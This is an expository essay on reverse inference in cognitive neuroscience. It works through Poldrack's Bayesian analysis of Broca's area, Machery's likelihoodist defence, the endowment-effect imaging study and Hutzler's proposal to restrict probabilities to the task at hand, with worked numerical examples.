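# Defenses of reverse inference in cognitive neuroscience, and whether they apply to artificial neural networks

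## What reverse inference is and why selectivity threatens it

In cognitive neuroscience, reverse inference means observing activity in some part of a person's brain and concluding that a particular mental process, such as fear or language processing, is taking place. Forward inference starts from a mental process and predicts which brain activity will accompany it. Most imaging experiments provide data for forward inference, because the experimenter picks a task, assumes that it engages the process of interest, and records brain activity. Reverse inference uses those data to interpret brain activity in cases where nobody has independently established which process is at work. Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued since 2006 about when this is legitimate. A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, where researchers look at which inputs activate a neuron and infer its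 function.

Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). As Epp, Castrillón and colleagues explain in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygenation and measures the activity of neurons only indirectly. A region shows "activation" when its signal is reliably higher during one task than during a comparison task or rest. Researchers dispute how closely the signal follows neural activity, but reverse inference would have problems even if scanners measured neurons perfectly.

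One example is a New York Times op-ed from October 2011, "You Love Your iPhone. Literally," in which Martin Lindstrom described scanning sixteen people aged 18 to 25 while they heard or watched a ringing, vibrating iPhone. The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, became active. Lindstrom associated the insula with love and compassion, and concluded that the sixteen loved their phones. Poldrack (2011), in *NYT Letter to the Editor*, replied with more than forty other researchers that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making it is associated more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. Yarkoni (2011), in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, argued that a sudden sound or picture draws attention and that attending to salient things activates the anterior insula, so almost any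 stimulus would probably have produced the same result.

*There and Up Again* (Del Pinal and Nathan, 2013) describes reverse inference as a way to choose between psychological accounts that predict the same behavior. For example, most people say they would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not throw someone into its path to save the five. This could be because they follow a moral rule against using people as means or because a negative emotion stops them, and their answers fit both accounts. When Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people in 2001, dilemmas like the second produced more activation in regions associated with negative emotion. Del Pinal and Nathan take this, along with other studies, to support the emotional account. Inferring emotion from activation in those regions is a reverse inference, so the strength of the imaging evidence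 depends on how reliable that inference is.

### An invalid argument that can still be evidence

The standard critique comes from Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, who set out the reasoning in three steps:

1. In the present study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were, supposedly, engaging process X.
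3. So task A engages process X.

This inference is not deductively valid. "X" does not follow from "If X, then Z" and "Z", just as a wet street does not prove that it has rained. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The inference would be valid if area Z were active if and only if process X took place, but brain regions rarely have such a one-to-one relation to mental processes.

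In the same paper, Poldrack said that this does not refute reverse inference. Scientists reason in the same invalid form whenever they count a successful prediction in favor of a theory, since another theory might have predicted the same thing. He cited the philosophical tradition, going back to Charles Sanders Peirce, that calls such reasoning abductive and considers it essential to discovery. He added that behavioral data have the same weakness, because a slow response can also come from more than one process. Two years earlier, Poldrack and Wagner had presented reverse inference in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* as a way for imaging to inform cognitive theory, with activation in well-understood structures marking particular processes.

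*When fixing problems kills personal development*, a 2023 fMRI paper, reports that the critique nonetheless led some researchers to believe that all reverse inferences are invalid, a conclusion it calls unwarranted. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, a 2025 paper on the social uses of brain data, also sets an all-or-nothing standard, under which an inference from a brain pattern to anxiety is invalid if the pattern is consistent with other mental states. That standard is too strict if the aim is evidence rather than proof. A fever, for example, is consistent with many illnesses but still makes some of them more likely. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the activation raises the probability of the process, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to address this.

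### The Bayesian form

Write COG for "the process of interest is taking place" and ACT for "the region is active", and read the vertical bar as "given". Then:

P(COG | ACT) = P(ACT | COG) P(COG) / [P(ACT | COG) P(COG) + P(ACT | not-COG) P(not-COG)]

- P(COG | ACT) is the posterior, the probability of the process after the researcher has taken the activation into account.
- P(COG) is the prior, the probability of the process before that. Poldrack notes that it should strictly be P(COG | TASK), since a researcher who knows what the participants were doing already has some idea of which processes to expect.
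- P(ACT | COG) is the likelihood of the activation if the process is taking place. Forward inference supplies this number.
- P(ACT | not-COG) is the false-alarm rate, the probability of the activation when the process is absent. The hypothesis not-COG is a catch-all: some other process is at work, and it does not matter which.
- P(not-COG) is 1 minus the prior.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(ACT | COG) / P(ACT | not-COG). This ratio measures the region's selectivity, that is, how much more probable its activation is with the process than without it. If the ratio is 1, the activation carries no information about the process, however reliably the process produces it. (Poldrack words selectivity a little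 differently, as activation with the process relative to activation across all tasks. The trouble with that version is that "all tasks" includes the ones that engage the process, so the number shifts with how common they are.)

Lindstrom's inference is weak even on generous assumptions. Suppose that love always activated the insula, and that everything else activated it a third of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 3, so someone who began with a 5% probability that the participants loved their phones would end at about 14%. The problem is the insula's low selectivity, which a stronger forward inference could not fix, because the example already assumes that love always activates the insula.

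### The calculation for Broca's area

Poldrack tested a much more credible inference, from activation in Broca's area to language processing. Broca's area lies in the left frontal lobe, and its association with language is among the best known in neuroscience. He searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, for activation in a cube 20 mm wide, centered on a point that an earlier study had found active during both phonological and semantic processing. In September 2005, BrainMap held 3,222 experimental comparisons (one condition compared with another) from 749 papers. The first two columns below give the counts he found, and the last two are calculated from them.

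| | Activation | No activation | Total | Share with activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 | 0.191 |
| Non-language comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 | 0.085 |

The likelihood is therefore 0.191 and the false-alarm rate 0.085, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.26. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.69. By a convention that Poldrack attributes to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. The evidence here is therefore weak, even though this pairing of region and function is one of the most familiar in the field.

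The prior of 0.5 is also rather high. Poldrack observes that researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task does not directly manipulate the process, which is when the prior should be low. We could instead use the proportion of language comparisons in the database, which is 869 out of 3,222, or 0.27. The posterior is then 0.45, which is the 166 language comparisons that activated the region divided by all 365 comparisons that did. Someone who knew only that a BrainMap comparison had activated this part of Broca's area should therefore think it slightly more likely that the comparison did not involve language. To reach a posterior of 0.9 with this likelihood ratio, a researcher would need a prior of about 0.8, which means being fairly sure of the conclusion before looking at the brain data.

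These numbers depend on the researcher's choices, including the size of the region. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of different widths around the same point and found a ratio of 4.5 for a 4 mm cube, 2.4 for 12 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. The smallest cube would raise a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 0.82, which is respectable. But the part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so the usual inferences about "Broca's area" fall toward the weak end of this range.

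Another difficulty, which Poldrack considers the most important, is the labels. BrainMap classifies experiments under broad headings such as language, attention and memory, whereas a reverse inference is about a mental process. If participants in a non-language study silently named the pictures they saw, the resulting activation counts as a false alarm even though they were processing language. The true ratio for language processing could be higher than 2.26, and for some narrower process it could be higher or lower. The counts also treat comparisons as independent even when they come from the same paper, as many do. It seems safest to read 2.26 as a rough indication that the selectivity is modest.

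Broca's area is probably not unusual. According to Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, many, perhaps most, brain regions take part in several cognitive processes, sometimes in tasks that seem unrelated. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes a well-known example, the anterior cingulate cortex. Early studies showed that this region responds to cognitive conflict, and many later papers inferred conflict from its activation, until researchers found that physical or mental effort activates it even without conflict.

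When selectivity is low, Poldrack suggests raising the prior, either by choosing a task that very probably engages the process or by adding behavioral evidence. Greene's group used response times as behavioral evidence. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, people took longer to judge the harm appropriate than to judge it inappropriate, and in the other dilemmas the pattern reversed. The researchers read this as a sign of emotional conflict. Such evidence makes the conclusion more probable but doesn't change the likelihood ratio, so the brain data contribute as little as before.

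Imaging can also inform psychology without any selective regions. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, uses "forward inference" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean using qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between theories. In his example, people who recognized a word they had studied reported either remembering the occasion or just knowing the word. One region was more active for remembering and another for knowing. This crossover would be surprising if the two judgments differed only in the strength of a single kind of memory, so it is evidence for a second process, whatever each region does. The argument requires only that, within one experiment, the same process does not use different regions in different conditions. However, it does not identify the second process. A follow-up experiment suggested that activity in the "knowing"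 region tracked low confidence in the decision, which is compatible with a theory that has only one kind of memory.

### Predictive and functional conclusions

Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. A predictive reverse inference uses activity in a region only as a reliable sign that a process is taking place. A functional reverse inference also claims that the sign is reliable because the region's function is to carry out that process.

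Weiskopf compares predictive reverse inference to the use of biomarkers in medicine. Doctors use hemoglobin A1C levels as a marker of diabetes and the BRCA1 gene as a marker of breast cancer. A biomarker may be one of the causes of a disorder or a side effect that happens to be easy to measure, and for diagnosis the difference need not matter. The same can be true in the brain. Suppose region N1 carries out a process and its activity always triggers activity in region N2. An observer could detect the process equally well from either region, but would be wrong to conclude that N2 carries it out. His more practical example is a neural signature of deception, which could be useful in court without being the activity that implements the intent to deceive.

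Low selectivity weakens both the predictive and the functional conclusion, because a functional reverse inference includes the claim that the activity indicates the process. But high selectivity is enough to support only the predictive one. If N2 had a likelihood ratio of 50, it would be an excellent marker of the process, but we still wouldn't know its function. Weiskopf thinks that most of the debate has tacitly been about functional reverse inference, although writers have not always made clear which kind they mean. Poldrack's calculation applies directly only to the predictive question of how much an activation should raise confidence that a process is taking place.

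Defenders of reverse inference can change several parts of this argument. They can replace the catch-all not-COG with a single named rival and, as some philosophers propose, compare the two likelihoods without computing a posterior. They can also narrow the range of tasks, since the false-alarm rate of 0.085 averages over every kind of non-language experiment in BrainMap, and most of these may have no bearing on the task at hand. The probabilities could come from more and better data than 749 papers with coarse labels, and ACT could stand for a pattern across many regions instead of activation in one. Finally, defenders can draw a weaker conclusion, as Poldrack did at the end of his paper when he recommended reverse inference as a source of new hypotheses for later experiments to test.

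## Comparing two hypotheses instead of computing a posterior

In *In Defense of Reverse Inference* (2014), the philosopher Edouard Machery agrees with critics that reverse inferences, as researchers typically make them, are fallacious, and he sees no easy repair. But he argues that reverse inference escapes the problems critics have raised if researchers use it to judge which of two named processes the activation favors. The critics instead ask how probable a process is given the activation, which requires a prior and a false-alarm rate.

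The idea comes from likelihoodism, the view that likelihood ratios measure evidence regardless of prior beliefs. Howson (2016), in *How pseudo-hypotheses defeat a non-Bayesian theory of evidence*, traces this view to the statistician R. A. Fisher and to a 1972 book by the geneticist Anthony Edwards. Howson, a Bayesian, rejects likelihoodism.

### The law of likelihood

Likelihoodists rely on a principle that they call the law of likelihood. Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, quotes a version by the statistician Richard Royall. Suppose that two hypotheses, A and B, each give an observation some probability. The observation is evidence for A over B if and only if it is more probable under A, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. In a reverse inference, the observation is the activation and the hypotheses are two processes, COG1 and COG2:

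likelihood ratio = P(ACT | COG1) / P(ACT | COG2)

The priors P(COG1) and P(COG2) don't appear here. They matter only when someone wants to know what to believe:

P(COG1 | ACT) / P(COG2 | ACT) = likelihood ratio × P(COG1) / P(COG2)

For example, suppose one researcher thinks that fear and surprise are equally likely in some task, and another thinks that surprise is ten times as likely. If a region is active in 60% of cases of fear and 20% of cases of surprise, its activation multiplies the odds of fear by 3 for both researchers. The first ends up with odds of 3 to 1 for fear, and the second with odds of about 3 to 1 against it. They still disagree about which emotion is more likely, but they agree on the factor of 3, and a likelihoodist reports only that factor.

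Royall defended this separation of evidence from belief with the example of a medical test. A positive result is more probable in people who have the disease than in people who don't, so it is evidence of disease. If the disease is rare enough, someone who tests positive probably still doesn't have it, but Royall thought it wrong to call the positive result evidence against the disease. In the same way, activation in Broca's area was evidence for language even when it raised the probability of language from 0.27 to only 0.45.

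The minimum ratio is partly a matter of convention. According to John Byrd's comment on Mayo's post, Royall proposed that researchers not distinguish between two hypotheses until the ratio reaches 8, or 32 if they are more cautious. None of Poldrack's ratios for Broca's area reaches 8.

Likelihoodists avoid priors, but as a result they can't draw conclusions about any single hypothesis. As *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) explains, a posterior is absolute, so one can speak of the probability of fear on its own. A likelihood ratio always measures support for one hypothesis over another, and likelihoodists have no way to split it into separate amounts of support for each. An activation that favors fear over surprise by a factor of 3 might favor disgust over fear by a factor of 5.

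### Selectivity between two processes

Machery has since called the property this comparison needs "diagnosticity". A region is diagnostic if its activation is much more probable during one process than during another particular process. Diagnosticity is a weaker requirement than selectivity, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 processes are equally probable, that only one takes place at a time, and that a region is active 60% of the time during ten of them and 5% of the time during the other ten.

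By the usual standard, activation in this region is nearly useless as evidence. If the process of interest is one of the ten that often activate the region, the false-alarm rate across the remaining 19 is 0.31, and the likelihood ratio is 1.9. But against a single rival that rarely activates the region, the ratio is 12. The advantage of Machery's proposal is that the other nine processes that often activate the region don't affect this comparison. If the rival is one of those nine, however, the ratio is 1, and the activation does not help distinguish the two processes.

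In Yarkoni's example of this second kind, working memory and its rivals each activate a region 80% of the time, so naming a rival doesn't help. Low selectivity stops mattering only when the researcher doesn't need to rule out the other processes that activate the region.

The comparison can even weaken an inference. In the iPhone example, insula activation favored love over the catch-all by a factor of 3. But Yarkoni suggested attention as a rival, and if attention reliably activates the insula, the ratio is close to 1, even if love always activates it too.

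*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* recounts a similar difficulty that Klein raised about Greene's studies of moral dilemmas. Klein argued that if the regions Greene's group relied on have no specific function in either emotion or cognition, the imaging data are "an extremely weak test" of the theory. Because Greene compares two named rival hypotheses, the objection applies to Machery's version of reverse inference as much as to Poldrack's.

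### Whether neuroscientists can use the comparison

One of the five objections Machery answers is that researchers can't apply his proposal, because a hypothesis such as "the participant felt fear" doesn't imply a definite probability of activation. Mayo notes that Royall generally limits the law of likelihood to hypotheses that do give definite probabilities, and she considers such cases rather artificial. But researchers can estimate the probabilities through forward inference, since experiments that induce fear show how often fear activates a region. The comparison can also work without numerical estimates. Huang, in a Durham University thesis on theories of evidence, argues that likelihoodism suits poorly specified settings in which people can compare likelihoods only imprecisely. A researcher who knows only that fear activates a region more often than surprise does can conclude that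 activation favors fear over surprise, but not by how much.

The two likelihoods must also be comparable. Michael Lew, another commenter on Mayo's post, insists that both must come from the same statistical model. For imaging, this would mean at least using the same region and the same activation threshold for both. Poldrack's ratio depended heavily on the size of the cube, so someone who took one likelihood from a small region and the other from a large one could get almost any answer.

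Another objection is that neuroscientists aren't interested in comparative conclusions. This is true of some, such as Lindstrom, who wanted to say in his op-ed that people love their phones, not just that love fits the insula data better than boredom does. But others want to choose between theories, as Henson did for recognition memory. Del Pinal and Nathan argue that reverse inference often works best for this early in a field's development. Theories at that stage tend to involve very different mechanisms, such as following a rule and feeling distress, while the mechanisms in mature theories often use overlapping brain regions. A comparative conclusion leaves open that both theories are false, a limit that *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* notes for Henson's method.

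Machery also considers the worry that likelihoodist reverse inference may confuse neuroscientists. Readers of a paper that reports evidence for fear over surprise, for example, may conclude that the participants were afraid. But the Bayesian version, as researchers now use it, already invites a similar mistake. In *L'analisi bayesiana dell'inferenza inversa in neuroscienza*, Coraci and Cevolani point out that researchers often use flat priors, which treat the hypotheses as equally probable beforehand. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is the likelihood ratio divided by one plus the likelihood ratio. Poldrack's posterior of 0.69 for language is therefore 2.26 / 3.26, and contains the same information as the ratio. It looks like the probability that language processing took place, but it reflects only the strength of the evidence. Coraci and Cevolani say that a flat prior reduces the Bayesian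 analysis to a likelihoodist one, although they think the Bayesian account itself is sound.

This bears on the objection that Bayesian reverse inference is preferable anyway. Howson argues that the likelihood ratio matters because it turns prior odds into posterior odds, and that evidence has little point if it doesn't bear on what to believe. Greg Gandenberger, a philosopher sympathetic to the law of likelihood, concedes in a comment on Mayo's post that likelihoods alone cannot provide a good rule for what to accept. But a Bayesian also has a reason to publish the ratio. *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* quotes the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good, who observed that priors vary from person to person, so showing the likelihoods is useful for communication. Each reader can then supply a prior. Likelihoodists and Bayesians can therefore agree that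 an imaging paper comparing two specific processes should report the likelihood ratio, even though they disagree about whether anything more is needed before calling the result evidence.

### When the rival is only "something else"

The fifth objection concerns negative hypotheses. Researchers often want to know whether a process took place at all, and then the rival is the catch-all not-COG. It seems that a likelihoodist could just put P(ACT | not-COG) in the denominator and carry on. However, not-COG says only what didn't happen, so it gives the activation no definite probability. To get one, a researcher has to list the ways in which the process could be absent, C1, C2 and so on, and average over them:

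P(ACT | not-COG) = sum over i of P(ACT | Ci) × P(Ci | not-COG)

The Ci must exclude one another and together cover every case without the process. The second factor in each term is a prior, the probability of that alternative given that the process is absent. Howson uses an equivalent formula to argue that likelihoodists cannot keep priors out of their measure without "crippling restrictions on its domain".

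The priors matter more when the alternatives differ more in how often they activate the region. Suppose the process of interest activates a region 60% of the time, and the only two alternatives activate it 50% and 5% of the time. If the first alternative makes up 10% of the cases without the process, the false-alarm rate is 0.095 and the likelihood ratio is 6.3. If it makes up 80% of them, the same brain data and the same properties of the region give a false-alarm rate of 0.41 and a ratio of 1.5.

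The prior probability of the process of interest doesn't enter the formula, so two people could disagree about it and still agree on the ratio. They would, however, have to agree on the relative probabilities of the alternatives. In Poldrack's calculation, these came from BrainMap by default, because each kind of non-language experiment was weighted by the number of such comparisons in the database. The weights therefore reflect what researchers had chosen to study. The list of alternatives is also long, because mental processes can occur together and the Ci have to be combinations, such as attention with memory and attention without it.

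A likelihoodist can avoid all this by refusing to treat not-COG as a hypothesis. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) proposes the same rule for criminal trials. Under this rule, the defence must offer a substantive explanation, for instance that the accused was present but did not commit the act, because a bare "not guilty" gives the court nothing to compare. The explanations need not cover every possibility. The rule also seems reasonable for imaging, but it excludes a common use of reverse inference. Someone who finds an unexpected activation and wonders whether participants were anxious has to name another process it might indicate, and gets a separate answer for each alternative.

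### Two explanations of the endowment effect

Del Pinal and Nathan discuss a study of economic choice that does compare two explanations. People tend to put a higher price on things they own, which economists call the endowment effect. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, one group received coffee mugs and said at what prices they would sell them. A second group, without mugs, said at what prices they would rather have the money than a mug. Both groups had the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, but the median price was $7.12 for the owners and $3.12 for the second group. A third group said what they would pay to buy a mug, and their median price was $2.87.

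One explanation, which I will call the loss account, is that the thought of giving up something they own causes people fear or distress, which raises their asking price. Another, the attraction account, is that owners pay more attention to a thing's good features and less to its bad ones, so it looks better to them. Both predict that sellers will ask for more than buyers offer, so we can't decide between them from prices alone.

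Knutson, Wimmer and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Antecedents of the Endowment Effect*, scanned 24 people who considered six expensive products, such as iPods and digital cameras, at 18 prices. At different times, the participants were buying, selling, or choosing between the product and money. As Del Pinal and Nathan reconstruct the reasoning, earlier studies had linked the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the front of the brain, to liking a product and deciding to buy it. Other studies had linked the insula to distress. If ownership makes products look better, the nucleus accumbens should be more active when people view products they are selling than when they view products they are buying. If the thought of losing the products is distressing, the insula should be the region that is more active when people are selling.

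According to Del Pinal and Nathan, the right insula was more active in selling than in buying, and its activation was greater in people with a larger endowment effect. The nucleus accumbens showed no such increase. They conclude that the results favor the loss account, though not decisively.

In Machery's terms, there are two likelihood ratios here. The insula result supports the loss account to the extent that insula activation is more probable on that account than on the other. The missing increase in the nucleus accumbens supports it to the extent that a missing increase is more probable if ownership does not make products more attractive than if it does. A lack of activation is weak evidence against a process unless the process nearly always produces activation. Suppose, for illustration, that the nucleus accumbens marked attraction only as well as Broca's area marks language, activating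 19.1% of the time when the process occurs and 8.5% when it doesn't. The probability of no activation would be 0.809 with the process and 0.915 without it, a ratio of only 1.13 against the process. For a ratio of 8 with the same false-alarm rate, attraction would have to activate the region about 89% of the time.

The nucleus accumbens was probably a better marker than that. Knutson and colleagues found that it was more active for preferred products when they combined the buying and selling conditions, so it's harder to blame the missing increase on a measurement that couldn't detect liking at all. But the difference between buying and selling could be small enough to miss easily with 24 people. De Martino and colleagues also reported in 2009 that people with a larger endowment effect had a stronger signal in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. If that signal reflects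 attraction, it supports the account that the earlier study counted against.

Del Pinal and Nathan themselves call the insula especially problematic for reverse inference. The insula result is also a correlation across people rather than activation in a task, so its likelihood depends on how closely insula activation tracks the amount of distress each person feels. This is a stronger requirement than the insula being active when people are distressed.

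Even a large ratio would give no information about explanations outside the pair. Del Pinal and Nathan mention two: people value things they associate with themselves, and sellers want to avoid a bad deal. If the prospect of a bad deal is also distressing, insula activation does little to distinguish that explanation from the loss account. The behavioral data may be more informative on some of these questions. In Kahneman's experiments, owners did not rate the goods as more attractive than other participants did, which counts against the attraction account regardless of insula activation.

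### When the rival allows the same process

The attraction account doesn't rule out distress. Someone who has come to find a product more attractive may well be upset at the thought of losing it, as Del Pinal and Nathan acknowledge. Under the attraction account, the distress would be a by-product and would not set the price. So the inference has two steps, one from insula activation to distress and another from distress to the loss account. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) describes a similar gap in forensic evidence. A fingerprint match can strongly favor the hypothesis that the accused left the print, but the likelihood ratio for guilt also depends on other things, such as the accused's motive and alibi.

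Let M be a mechanism that requires some subprocess m, as the loss account requires distress. Let M* be a rival that doesn't require m but includes it, perhaps as a by-product, with probability q. The region is active with probability a when m occurs and with probability b when it doesn't. If the two mechanisms affect the region only through m, then:

P(ACT | M) = a

P(ACT | M*) = aq + b(1 − q)

likelihood ratio of M to M* = a / [aq + b(1 − q)]

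Del Pinal and Nathan note that m is certain given M and less than certain given M*, so finding m always supports M over M*. With the Broca's area figures, a = 0.191 and b = 0.085, and with q = 0.5, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.4. The evidence was already weak, with a ratio of about 2.2, and the second step removes more than half of the excess over 1.

Choosing a more selective region can raise the ratio to at most 1/q. The ratio would reach that limit if b were zero, so that the region never became active without m. It can't go higher because M* would itself produce m, and with it the activation, in a fraction q of cases. The table gives the ratio for three regions. The first has the selectivity that Poldrack found for Broca's area, and the other two are invented.

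| Probability q that the rival includes m | Region with a/b = 2.26 | Region with a/b = 10 | Region with a/b = 50 | Upper limit, 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.26 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At q = 0.5, even a region with a ratio of 50 for distress yields a likelihood ratio of less than 2 in favor of the loss account. A region with a ratio of 10 for distress would reach Royall's threshold of 8 only if q were below 0.03. The researcher would need to be almost sure that people who find their possessions more attractive don't mind losing them, which seems doubtful.

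It isn't obvious where q should come from. If the attraction account specified a rate of distress among owners, q would be part of the hypothesis and a likelihoodist could use it. But the account as stated allows for distress without specifying how common it is. It therefore covers two hypotheses, attraction with distress and attraction without it, and q is the probability of the first given that one of them is true. So the comparison still needs a prior, even though it uses a named rival. A strict likelihoodist could decline to choose a value for q and compare the loss account with each version separately. The ratio is then a/b against attraction without distress and 1 against attraction with distress, so the activation cannot favor the loss account over attraction with distress, the version that most needs ruling out.

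Other kinds of evidence can address this more directly. For the moral dilemmas, Del Pinal and Nathan cite an experiment in which people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge after the experimenters put them in a good mood. They also cite studies in which patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approved of pushing him unusually often. If emotion were only a by-product of following a moral rule, changing the emotion should not change the answer.

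### Rivals chosen after the fact

Mayo's main objection to the law of likelihood is that a researcher can always find a hypothesis that fits the data better. Royall himself discussed an example in which someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. This result has a probability of 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so under the law, the card supports the trick deck over the normal one by a factor of 52. Any other card would have supported some other trick deck just as strongly. In Howson's more extreme version, the hypothesis is that Santa willed the exact sequence that came up in 100 coin flips. Its likelihood ratio against a fair coin is 2^100, or about 10^30.

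Reverse inference is vulnerable to this because researchers often see the activation first and look for a process afterwards. Suppose a researcher examines 20 regions, each linked to a different process as strongly as Broca's area is linked to language. Suppose also that none of the 20 processes takes place and that the regions respond independently. Each region then has an 8.5% chance of being active, and the chance that at least one is active is 83%. The researcher will usually be able to report a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 favoring the presence of some process that didn't occur over its absence. Each ratio is calculated correctly, but the procedure would produce a favorable ratio most of the time whatever the participants were doing.

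Royall answered that people who raise the trick-deck case confuse evidence with belief. The card does favor the trick deck, and people remain unconvinced because they thought such a deck very improbable to begin with. Howson thinks this answer concedes the objection, because if we need a prior to stop the Santa hypothesis from beating every serious theory, the ratio can't measure evidence on its own. In his view, a Bayesian can dismiss Santa by giving it a prior of effectively zero.

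Mayo doesn't accept the appeal to priors from either side. A hypothesis that a researcher constructed to fit the data can be plausible, and it has the same prior and likelihood as if the researcher had stated it in advance. She argues that the test is still worse, because the researcher has done little that could have exposed an error. To measure this, we have to ask how often the procedure would give such a ratio if the hypothesis were false, as in the 83% above. But that means considering results that did not occur, and she writes in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) that the law of likelihood forbids this once the data are in.

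Lew requires the hypotheses to belong to a single statistical model, which is meant to exclude hypotheses such as the trick deck. He argues that a hypothesis on which whatever happened had to happen belongs to a different model from its ordinary rivals, so the law doesn't compare them. This may exclude the Santa hypothesis, but it doesn't help much with imaging. Fear, surprise and disgust are all ordinary hypotheses, and a researcher who picks whichever one best fits the active region hasn't changed models. Byrd makes the related point that sampling error can make the data favor the wrong hypothesis even within one model.

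The endowment-effect study is less vulnerable than most, because both explanations were published before the scans, as were studies linking the two regions to attraction and distress. A likelihoodist can recommend that everyone name the two processes and the region before collecting data. But the law of likelihood gives no reason to do so, because the likelihood ratio is the same whether the rival was chosen before or after the data were collected.

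## Restricting the probabilities to the task at hand

Poldrack's false-alarm rate for Broca's area covered every kind of non-language task, but a researcher whose participants are reading words has little reason to care how often the area responds to smells or finger movements. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed calculating the probabilities within the task the participants are doing. He keeps the posterior and the catch-all hypothesis not-COG, but changes the set of tasks used to calculate the probabilities.

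As Del Pinal and Nathan write out the proposal, the task becomes a condition in every term of Bayes' theorem:

P(COG | ACT & TASK) = P(ACT | COG & TASK) P(COG | TASK) / [P(ACT | COG & TASK) P(COG | TASK) + P(ACT | not-COG & TASK) P(not-COG | TASK)]

Poldrack had already made the prior depend on the task, and Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, introduce the role of the task in the same way. Hutzler's formula also makes both probabilities of activation depend on the task, so it can change the likelihood ratio, which a change in the prior alone would not do.

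The overall false-alarm rate is an average of the rates within each task t:

P(ACT | not-COG) = sum over t of P(ACT | not-COG & t) × P(t | not-COG)

If the rates differ a lot between tasks, their average may be a poor guide to any one task. Fixing the task also makes it easier to weight the alternatives within not-COG, because the experimenter who designed the task can give roughly zero weight to processes it doesn't involve.

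Hutzler's thought experiment concerns the left fusiform gyrus, a strip of cortex on the underside of the brain. Suppose that this region is active when people look up a word in the mental lexicon, their store of known words, and also when they see faces. Participants read words in a scanner, and the region becomes active. If we calculate over all tasks, every face experiment that activates the region lowers the probability that these participants accessed the lexicon. That seems wrong, because nobody showed them a face. Restricting the calculation to the task they performed excludes the face experiments.

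The premise about faces is realistic. Müller, Höhner and Eickhoff combined 77 experiments on face processing and found that they consistently involved the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain. But faces aren't the only rival. *The left occipitotemporal cortex does not show preferential activity for words* reports that a visual region often active during reading, and overlapping the left fusiform gyrus, was no more active for words or letter strings than for other finely detailed, high-contrast images. If the region responds to visual detail of that kind, the rival is present on every trial of a word task, whether or not the participant recognizes the word, and the ratio within word tasks could be close to 1. So the restriction can weaken an inference as well as strengthen it. Cao and Reimann, who retell the thought experiment, add that ruling out other processes by design depends heavily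 on how much researchers know about the region.

### What the restriction can change

The restriction helps in this invented example. Researchers have scanned people during 400 tasks, 100 of which are lexical, meaning that they require access to the mental lexicon. In 100 of the 400 tasks, participants look at printed words. Some of these word tasks are not lexical, because participants only count letters or judge the typeface.

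| | Lexical tasks that activate the region | Non-lexical tasks that activate it | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 tasks | 80 of 100 | 110 of 300 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| The 100 word tasks | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 8 | 0.89 |
| The other 300 tasks | 32 of 40 | 106 of 260 | 2.0 | 0.66 |

The likelihood is 0.8 in every row. The ratio rises within word tasks because the false-alarm rate falls from 0.37 to 0.10. Nearly all the false alarms come from tasks without words, such as looking at faces, and those tasks are irrelevant when the person is reading.

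Restricting the calculation to word tasks changes the ratio as well as the prior. Suppose the prior is the share of lexical tasks, which is 0.25 overall and 0.6 among word tasks. The posterior is then 0.42 over all tasks and 0.92 within word tasks. If we updated only the prior and kept the overall ratio of 2.2, the posterior would be 0.77. The rest of the increase comes from the lower false-alarm rate within word tasks, which raises the ratio.

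The task alone may make a process very probable before anyone looks at the scan. If participants have to say what each word means, lexical access might be 95% probable from the instructions alone. A ratio of 8 would then raise the probability to 99%, and the overall ratio of 2.2 would raise it to 98%, so it hardly matters which one we use. A missing activation would change the probability more. It is 4.5 times as probable without lexical access as with it, so it would lower the probability from 95% to 81%. The restricted inference is therefore most useful when the task leaves doubt about the process but researchers already know how the region behaves in that task.

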